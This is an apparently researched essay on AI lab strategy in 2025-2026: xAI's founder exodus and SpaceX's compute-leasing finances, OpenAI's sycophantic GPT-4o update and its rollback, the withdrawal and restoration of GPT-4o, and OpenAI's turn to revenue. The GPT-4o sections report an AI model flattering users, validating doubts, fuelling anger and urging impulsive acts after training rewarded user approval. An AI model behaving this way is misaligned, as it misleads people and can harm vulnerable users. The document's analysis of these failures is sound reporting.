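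Their case looked stronger after 13 March, when Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". SpaceX had bought xAI for $250 billion less than six weeks earlier. If Musk already believed this in February, he had SpaceX pay that price for a lab he thought needed rebuilding.

By then most of the founders had left. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 February that half of the founding team, counting Musk as a member, had left. A month later Fortune (2026) reported that nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had gone. The last two had left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The article argued that the lab's problems had to be organisational, since people were leaving just as it gained SpaceX's money, and that money could not rebuild a research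 culture after its creators left.

The founders left for different reasons. Greg Yang left because of illness, and Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm. Jimmy Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models. The merger may also have made leaving easier, because it turned the founders' xAI shares into stock in a company that was about to go public. Still, it is hard to explain why all 11 founders left within three years unless something was wrong at the lab, and Musk's description of the lab supports that reading.

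The rebuilding hasn't produced a leading model yet. In August SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report based on five anonymous insiders and summarised in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). In February he had divided xAI into four teams, one of which worked on generating images. By November the company had laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

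### Profits from computers rather than Grok

Outsiders relied on estimates of xAI's finances until SpaceX's listing in June 2026 gave them the first audited figures. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook report, scored xAI 5.4 out of 10 and put its annual revenue at about $500 million from selling developers access to Grok, or $3.2 billion including revenue linked to X. SpaceX's purchase price for xAI was 500 times the first figure and 78 times the second.

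SpaceX had to restate its past accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X, because Musk had controlled all three companies. The restated accounts show that the combined AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, of which $1.84 billion came from advertising and $1.36 billion from Grok and everything else. SpaceX's purchase price for xAI was 184 times that $1.36 billion.

Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter it also accounted for $7.72 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* concluded that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was "effectively subsidizing" xAI. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) called the whole company "wildly unprofitable" and reported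 that X and xAI together had $818 million in revenue in the first quarter, about a third less than Twitter alone once took in during a quarter.

The AI business's revenue then nearly tripled, from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that analysts had expected $6.47 billion. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Starlink and related services contributed $2.37 billion of this, so the rest of the company at least covered its running costs.

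Much of the growth came from leasing computing capacity to rivals. SpaceX built enormous data centres for Grok and now leases much of the capacity to other companies, chiefly Anthropic. One unnamed customer, which The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes to be Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. SpaceX's three businesses sold about $7.8 billion in that quarter, so this customer paid roughly $1.5 billion. If all of that was for compute, it made up about 60% of the AI business's sales.

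Before the listing, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argued that the valuable asset was the computers rather than Grok, because Anthropic was unlikely to rent servers from a competitor whose model was a serious threat. The third-quarter results support that argument. A company can rent out servers successfully and still have a weak research lab, so the results don't refute The Next Web's March verdict on xAI, though some investors might read them that way.

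Musk deserves some credit for the outcome. A lab that builds its own data centres can rent them out if its model disappoints, while a lab with long leases may find it harder to pass them on. But renting worked so well in 2026 because other labs were very short of compute, and Musk probably didn't plan Grok's data centres around Anthropic's needs. The analyst Craig Moffett doubts that such demand can last unless businesses outside the technology industry start paying for AI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

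*SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, plans capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, about twice the third quarter's $19.6 billion. SpaceX's shares fell 11% after its first results as a listed company in August, although S&P Global (2026) found that analysts had become more positive about its growth. SpaceX had told analysts it expected to reach an annual pace of $100 billion in revenue by the end of the year. That would take monthly sales of about $8.3 billion, compared with an average of $4.9 billion in the third quarter.

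### How a parent's accounts hide a lab

SpaceX tells investors more about its AI business than Alphabet or Meta does. Listed companies report profits for each main segment, but they have some freedom in defining those segments.

| Parent | Segments it reports | Where the lab's costs and sales go |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Services, Google Cloud, Other Bets | The cost of developing general AI models goes into a central category; sales go into Services and Cloud |
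| Meta | Family of Apps, Reality Labs | Mostly Family of Apps, with Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| SpaceX | Space, Connectivity, Super Intelligence | Super Intelligence, with Cursor, X's advertising and leased compute |

Alphabet used to count DeepMind among its Other Bets, a group of experimental businesses. It moved DeepMind's results into central costs at the start of 2023, shortly before the merger. This was reasonable, because DeepMind's work was becoming useful to every part of Google, but it also means outsiders cannot calculate whether Gemini makes money. When someone asks Gemini a question instead of searching, Google may gain a Gemini user and lose a search ad, and Alphabet reports both effects in the same segment.

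For this reason Rolfes left Google and Meta out of PitchBook's ranking of AI companies. Gemini might account for only 5% to 10% of Alphabet's value, and investors can't buy that part separately.

Capital spending is a misleading substitute for the cost of a lab inside a larger company. Meta's $130 billion to $145 billion covers the whole company, including the computers that run Instagram. Treating that total as the cost of Muse will overstate what the lab costs, but counting only the lab's salaries will badly understate it.

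SpaceX's accounts have become less informative as its AI business has grown. The company divides the business's third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines leased compute, Cursor and Grok. At its contracted rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion of the second figure. Grok must have brought in less than the remaining $3.3 billion, and perhaps much less, since that amount also includes Cursor's sales and other leases.

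The newsletter theinnovationattorney found similar gaps in the prospectus, which gave no separate figures for Grok subscriptions or sales to developers and didn't show how much of the company's compute was in use. SpaceX did disclose that the AI business had 550 million monthly users and 6.3 million paying subscribers, or about 1.1% of users. But many of those users probably came for X rather than Grok, so the percentage is a poor measure of how well Grok sells.

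### What a controlling founder changes

Founders with this much power can reverse a decision quickly. Zuckerberg appointed a new head of AI within about three months of a disappointing model, and he abandoned Meta's best-known AI policy when it no longer suited the business. He didn't need to first persuade investors, who, according to Witman, have "flinched" at each increase in spending. OpenAI, by contrast, took ten months to change its corporate structure and had to drop the main part of its plan to get the approval of two attorneys general.

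A rich parent company also lets a lab be wrong for longer. An independent company that had launched Bard and then spent two years catching up would have had to raise money while its products were widely mocked. Google could carry on because search was still very profitable. Starlink supported xAI in the same way, on a smaller scale, in the first half of 2026.

People inside a lab that belongs to a larger company have a much harder time objecting effectively. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want one company to control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. In both cases the people in control could refuse or remove a check on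 their power without the kind of public fight OpenAI had.

Someone who disagrees can still leave, as xAI's founders did, but leaving doesn't change the decision. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says the company fired him after he objected on safety grounds. No court has established whether this is true. At Meta, more than 200 researchers report directly to Wang, so a worried researcher needs to convince only one manager, but Wang has very little time to hear from each of them.

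Susan Li's warning shows the limits of a senior executive's objection. She could explain the danger to Wang, but Zuckerberg made the decision, and he can remove the directors who might have stopped him.

The speed and patience that helped these labs can also prolong a mistake. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that few people wanted to visit. Meta reports that work as a separate segment, Reality Labs, which lost about $19 billion in 2025. Shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, but they could see those losses every quarter, whereas they have no such figure for Meta's AI lab.

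## OpenAI's withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Twice in 2025, complaints from ChatGPT users made OpenAI reverse a decision within a week. Both decisions concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people too heavily. In August the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision.

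### How approval ratings produced flattery

Labs keep training a chatbot after its release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem (a company's published account of what caused a fault and what it will change), explains how it makes these updates. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

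The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

For example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes answers like it more common.

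When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the updated ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Some of its other behaviour was more worrying. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Good scores and a vague warning

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

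For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users too much.

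Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem without formally giving it as a reason to stop the release. Both also came after the update had failed, which gave OpenAI a reason to make the warning sound vague and the testers a reason to make it sound clear.

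OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good scores against the testers' impressions, and they released HH because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later said this decision was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the scores over the testers.

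Releasing the update was a poor decision even given what OpenAI knew at the time. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval, then treated users' approval in the A/B test as evidence that the training had worked. A flattering model tends to do well in such a test because people enjoy flattery. The testers' impressions were the best evidence without this flaw. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and stopping for every one would cause many delays. But the existing version already worked, so OpenAI could have spent a few more days finding out what felt wrong about the new one.

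### The rollback and what it left in place

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

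The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter postmortem, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they seldom hear about launches that a company blocks, so they can't easily tell whether the rule on blocking launches, the most important of these changes, works.

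The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises were, or how many of the people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI also had evidence from a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. Either way, the result was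 a reason to be wary of counting daily return visits as a success. The study began in the autumn of 2024, so OpenAI probably had the result when it chose HH.

### GPT-5 takes away the menu

Until August 2025, ChatGPT's paying users chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Altman had promised to simplify it, writing in February, "We hate the model picker as much as you do" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison pointed out that many people never used the menu and so missed a year of improvements.

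GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August, came with a router, a system that chooses which model answers each prompt. Simple questions go to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. A router can spare users a confusing choice, but it also lets a lab save money by sending more questions to cheaper models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users had little reason to trust a company to choose for them.

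On the same day, OpenAI retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, without notice. Developers who paid to build on the models could still use them. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025), OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice for 700 million weekly users. But it could have made the router the default and left the old models in a settings menu.

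According to a note from Altman quoted by Willison (2025), the router then failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many people therefore first tried GPT-5 when it was working badly, and they had no older model to switch to. One Reddit user, who wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. Other users complained that their work routines no longer functioned.

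Altman promised on 8 August that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. According to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, GPT-5 was still the only option on the afternoon of Monday 11 August. GPT-4o returned the next day for all paying users, but not for free users. Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model again.

### Who protested, and why OpenAI was surprised

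*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks, and some did both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that the forced switch helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

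This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, and complaining of having no choice is already close to claiming a right to one. Commenters' feelings also varied a lot. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English speaker who found the new model worse at reasoning.

Altman said OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy to get a better model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used for work. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that failing to keep GPT-4o for a while "was a miss" and that he was surprised by how attached people were (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, 2025).

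OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised than these answers suggest. In its May postmortem, it had named people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" as one of the biggest lessons of the flattery episode. Some of its researchers had worried as early as 2020 about people who depended on Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Shortly before launching GPT-5, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of "delusion or emotional dependency". It evidently understood attachment as a safety problem but did not plan for it when it withdrew the model. The launch rules it wrote in May dealt with how a new model behaves, so they did little to make anyone consider what users would lose when the old one was withdrawn.

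Altman was probably right that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model. He also said that OpenAI's revenue from developers roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 launched. That is good evidence of demand for GPT-5, but it can't justify removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because developers could still use both models.

### A partial return

Paying users could select GPT-4o again, but from September a different model sometimes answered them. Turley confirmed that month that ChatGPT might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. The users most attached to GPT-4o valued these conversations most.

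OpenAI had a reasonable safety case for switching. In October psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The company also had a commercial reason to make its newer models friendlier. That month Turley told staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

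The router lasted four months for most people. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, had suggested that it might be the future of AI despite the protests. On 11 December OpenAI stopped automatically sending hard questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo interpreted this as a way to save money in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o partly so that the software could choose the model, but it gave up much of that automatic choice before it finally retired GPT-4o.

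### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more of GPT-4o's warmth and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Other customers kept it for longer, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026):

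| Customers | When GPT-4o access ends |
|---|---|
| Free users of ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 |
| Paying individuals | 13 February 2026 |
| Businesses and universities, in custom versions of ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers | 14 January 2027 |

The announcement did not mention danger. But *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by To Vima, reports that officials said in internal meetings they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said publicly that newer models had more guardrails against "bad attachments", according to *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)* (2026).

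Fifteen days is not "plenty of notice" for a routine retirement, and Platformer had recommended several months. A quick withdrawal made sense if the model was dangerous, but that makes it harder to defend OpenAI's decision to sell access to it for the previous six months, since August. Altman said in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, and in the same session promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. OpenAI could answer that taking a companion away abruptly is also dangerous, and that it needed time to build a replacement people would accept. But that would also have been a good reason to announce a retirement date in October.

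### What 0.1% leaves out

OpenAI counted GPT-4o's users as a share of everyone on ChatGPT, most of whom could not choose the model, so the figure understated its use among those who could. GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

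An average also gives someone with a mild preference the same weight as someone like Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, told the Journal that removing the model could lead to suicides. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users pleaded with Altman and others built their own imitations.

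The size of the protest was also easy to overestimate. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, most heavily concentrated around the model's final retirement. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu used a smaller version of GPT-4o to categorize the posts, so these percentages may not be exact.

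*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes the complaint that the newer models were colder. It suggests that the protest was closer to grief than to a rational assessment of lost ability. Grief may explain much of the anger, but a writer whose work suffered after the switch also had a practical complaint. And people can miss a model's familiar manner even when its replacement scores just as well for empathy.

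People who thought the model was unsafe believed OpenAI had acted too late. By February a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, said the company should have moved faster. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had gathered involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for more than a year, so it might account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. The October comparison with GPT-5 is better evidence because it tested both models on the same kinds of problem.

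### Quick to reverse, slow to prepare

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update four days after starting to release it. In August, one day after removing GPT-4o, the company promised to restore it. Platformer gave OpenAI credit for acting swiftly in August, and it deserves some, because Altman could have told users to wait until they got used to GPT-5.

But both mistakes were easy to notice, because users shared ChatGPT's absurd praise almost immediately and could see that a model was missing. The March version's milder flattery attracted less ridicule, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. Those months probably mattered more to vulnerable users than the few days HH was available.

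The speed of the August reversal also counts against the original decision. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in days because it was still running the model for developers. With some extra compute, it could have kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT's model menu from the start. It would have avoided most of the protest by announcing a retirement date and letting people compare the two models until then.

OpenAI's later practice has been closer to that. When it changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). That is about six times the notice it gave GPT-4o's users in January.

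## OpenAI's move from many products to near-term revenue

In the nine months from May 2025, while it was deciding which models to keep in ChatGPT's menu, OpenAI also announced or released a video app, a web browser, a shopping service, advertising and a plan for its own devices. By August 2026 it had closed or cut back most of them. In December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to choose projects by the revenue they would bring in.

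### Competing with Google and the iPhone

Altman explained part of the thinking on a podcast in the summer of 2026. He recalled the investor Peter Thiel telling him that ChatGPT had the power of Google's search box, because people could type anything into it, and that OpenAI should put more effort into that. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes the plan that followed as an attempt to compete with Google through a big consumer product supported by ads. Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app and then the delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI in 2025 to lead it.

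| Project | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics team | Rebuilt in 2024 | Disbanded by 13 November 2026 |
| Devices | May 2025: deal to buy the designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up for about $6.5 billion | Still in development |
| Shopping inside ChatGPT | 29 September 2025 | March 2026: OpenAI hands payment back to the shops |
| Sora video app | 30 September 2025 | March 2026: OpenAI announces its closure |
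| Adult mode, allowing erotica | 14 October 2025: Altman promises it for December | Delayed, then shelved in March 2026 |
| Atlas browser | 21 October 2025 | Shelved as a separate product by August 2026 |
| Disney characters in Sora | 11 December 2025, with a planned $1 billion investment by Disney | Ended with Sora in March 2026 |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | 9 February 2026: tests begin in the United States | Growing |

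Four of these announcements came in just over three weeks in the autumn of 2025. On 1 December, just after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents.

The new priorities didn't last long. OpenAI signed the Disney deal ten days later and began testing ads ten weeks later, although Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. The code red was also meant to protect a consumer chatbot from Google, and OpenAI had not yet decided that its biggest problem was business customers.

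The larger cuts came in March 2026. That month OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to Codex, its coding agent, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Brockman explained why six months later in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, calling Sora "amazing technology" but saying OpenAI was too short of computing power to put entertainment ahead of other work.

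The adult mode doesn't fit that explanation as well. It would have needed little new technology and would probably have sold subscriptions, so a company that cared only about quick revenue might have kept it. But it would also have brought reputational and legal risks to OpenAI, which was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users.

### Why coding became the centre

A coding agent reads a company's software, writes changes and tests them, often working for hours without help. This makes it easier to sell than a chatbot. Free ChatGPT users cost OpenAI money and bring in revenue only through ads, while subscribers on a fixed plan pay the same each month however much the model improves. An engineer's agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens in a month, and an employer will pay for them if that saves a day of the engineer's time.

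Brockman told Stratechery that chat isn't necessarily a good match for more intelligent models, because people who use it instead of a search engine may not notice the improvement. Programmers notice quickly, because better models finish jobs that earlier ones could not.

Anthropic acted on this sooner. It released Claude Code in February 2025 and announced in September that the tool's run-rate revenue had passed $500 million. OpenAI had a rival product and strong models. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME magazine article, reports Brockman's view that OpenAI's models had always led on coding benchmarks. But the company had paid too little attention to what developers need in their work, such as a tool that can resume an interrupted task or handle many files. It had also trusted good scores too much in the case of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

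OpenAI then merged the teams behind Codex and ChatGPT and put Codex's abilities into a product called ChatGPT Work. In July 2026 its business revenue passed its consumer revenue for the first time. By late August its total revenue run-rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that cites the Financial Times. Revenue grew partly because OpenAI charged much less for GPT-5.6, its main model that summer, than Anthropic did for Fable 5.

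### Altman's admission

*Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article, is based on two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and more than 20 interviews. Altman told Heath, "We clearly had some missteps as a company." eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) quotes the rest of the answer, in which Altman said OpenAI had fallen behind in product direction and in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. He also acknowledged that the company had spread itself too thin.

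The pretraining error may be the more serious one. A lab can close a video app in a month and give its chips to another team, but a weak base model limits every product built on it, and a better one takes much longer to train. Closing side projects helps only if a shortage of chips or attention caused the research problem, which is unclear from Altman's published remarks.

OpenAI had confidentially filed to list its shares two months earlier, so it had reason to present its troubles as mistakes already corrected. The admission is still believable, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares has little reason to invent failures.

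### Fourteen departures and one bigger job

By late August, Business Insider had counted 14 executive departures from OpenAI in 2026. The heads of Sora and of the science division left in April. Simo, second only to Altman, went on medical leave that month and stepped down in July. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August. The heads of safety systems and ethics also left that summer.

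Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. This may be true of Dresser. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman phoned her in August, after she had been at the company only eight months, to tell her that her time there was ending. But underperformance can't explain every departure. Simo gave her health as the reason, Lightcap said he wanted to start something new, and the heads of Sora and science ran work that OpenAI was cutting back. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counts at least 11 departures between April and mid-July and treats them as a result of the change in strategy, though it notes that Simo herself had helped cut the side projects.

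Brockman's job grew as others left. He first took over product work while Simo was on leave, and in May he took charge of all products. OpenAI divided them into four groups, which Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* lists as the core product and platform, business customers, consumers, and a fourth group for infrastructure, advertising and growth. In July, PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would keep the ChatGPT business. He also gained control of nearly all of OpenAI's commercial operations. Parekh writes that he now answers only to Altman. In December, Lichtenberg's *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public* (2026) reported that he and Altman talk six times a day.

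Putting one person in charge helps a company that is short of chips. Hayden Field, the reporter interviewed by The Verge, said every executive at OpenAI had struggled over how to divide compute between research and products. Brockman can settle such arguments himself. But fewer people are now in a position to tell him he is wrong. Simo, who had come to build a consumer business, would have been an obvious person to question a plan that made user numbers less important, but she had left by the time he wrote it.

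Brockman, too, was close to some of the work that Altman says fell behind. He told reporters in July that in 2025 he had been "very focused" on compute and "model execution".

### Fewer products, but no fewer plans

eWeek concluded in August that OpenAI was narrowing its products but not its ambitions. It was still pursuing custom chips, data centres, consumer devices, humanoid robots and possibly brain-computer interfaces. 爱范儿 wondered whether a company that had just admitted losing focus really knew what its main business was. Field said that OpenAI had been getting advice ahead of its listing to set itself apart from Anthropic, which gave it a reason to lean back into consumer products and hardware.

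It can be hard to tell whether OpenAI has dropped a project or changed how it pursues it, as with its robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, found OpenAI's booth empty at a robotics conference in Austin that November. The company confirmed that it had moved the robotics researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into the product organisation under Brockman. It said it remained committed to robots, and Altman still aims to show a humanoid robot publicly in 2027.

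OpenAI gave a technical explanation. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build robot software on models like Sora, which have to learn something about how objects move to make realistic videos. General models such as GPT-6 Astra then proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted the decision similarly, as a sign that OpenAI no longer saw robotics as "a special problem".

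The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, and closing the team served both purposes. If OpenAI shows a working robot in 2027, it will be easier to believe that the company only reorganised the work.

### Growth stops in the autumn

OpenAI's revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was nearly 20% below the company's target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two flat months don't prove that growth has ended, but they came at a bad time because OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027.

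The run-rate is also partly a forecast. OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to the income it projects from its other services over a year, based on recent use. A busy month can therefore raise the figure well before the company has earned the money.

Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that customers had not increased their spending. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) linked the stall to OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI responded that its business run-rate had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly. Both accounts could be true, since most of that doubling would have happened before the stall.

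Shao puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, while Landymore puts it at $13.5 billion. The Next Web described the lower figure as an adjusted loss, so the higher one may include costs it excludes, such as stock-based compensation. Both figures exceed the roughly $10 billion of revenue that The Next Web reported for the quarter.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, so it wasn't about to run out. But by December it was struggling to complete a further $20 billion round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The $20 billion would last a little over five months at the 2026 rate.

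About 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, and 100 million of them paid. The other 1.1 billion brought in money only through advertising.

### The December memo

Brockman sent his memo on Thursday 3 December, the day the Journal reported the shortfall. He called "time-discounted revenue" the company's north star. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, defines the term as today's value of expected future revenue. He wrote that staff should consider how a project would affect revenue before starting it. Weekly users had become a "proxy metric", because turning them into money takes a further step.

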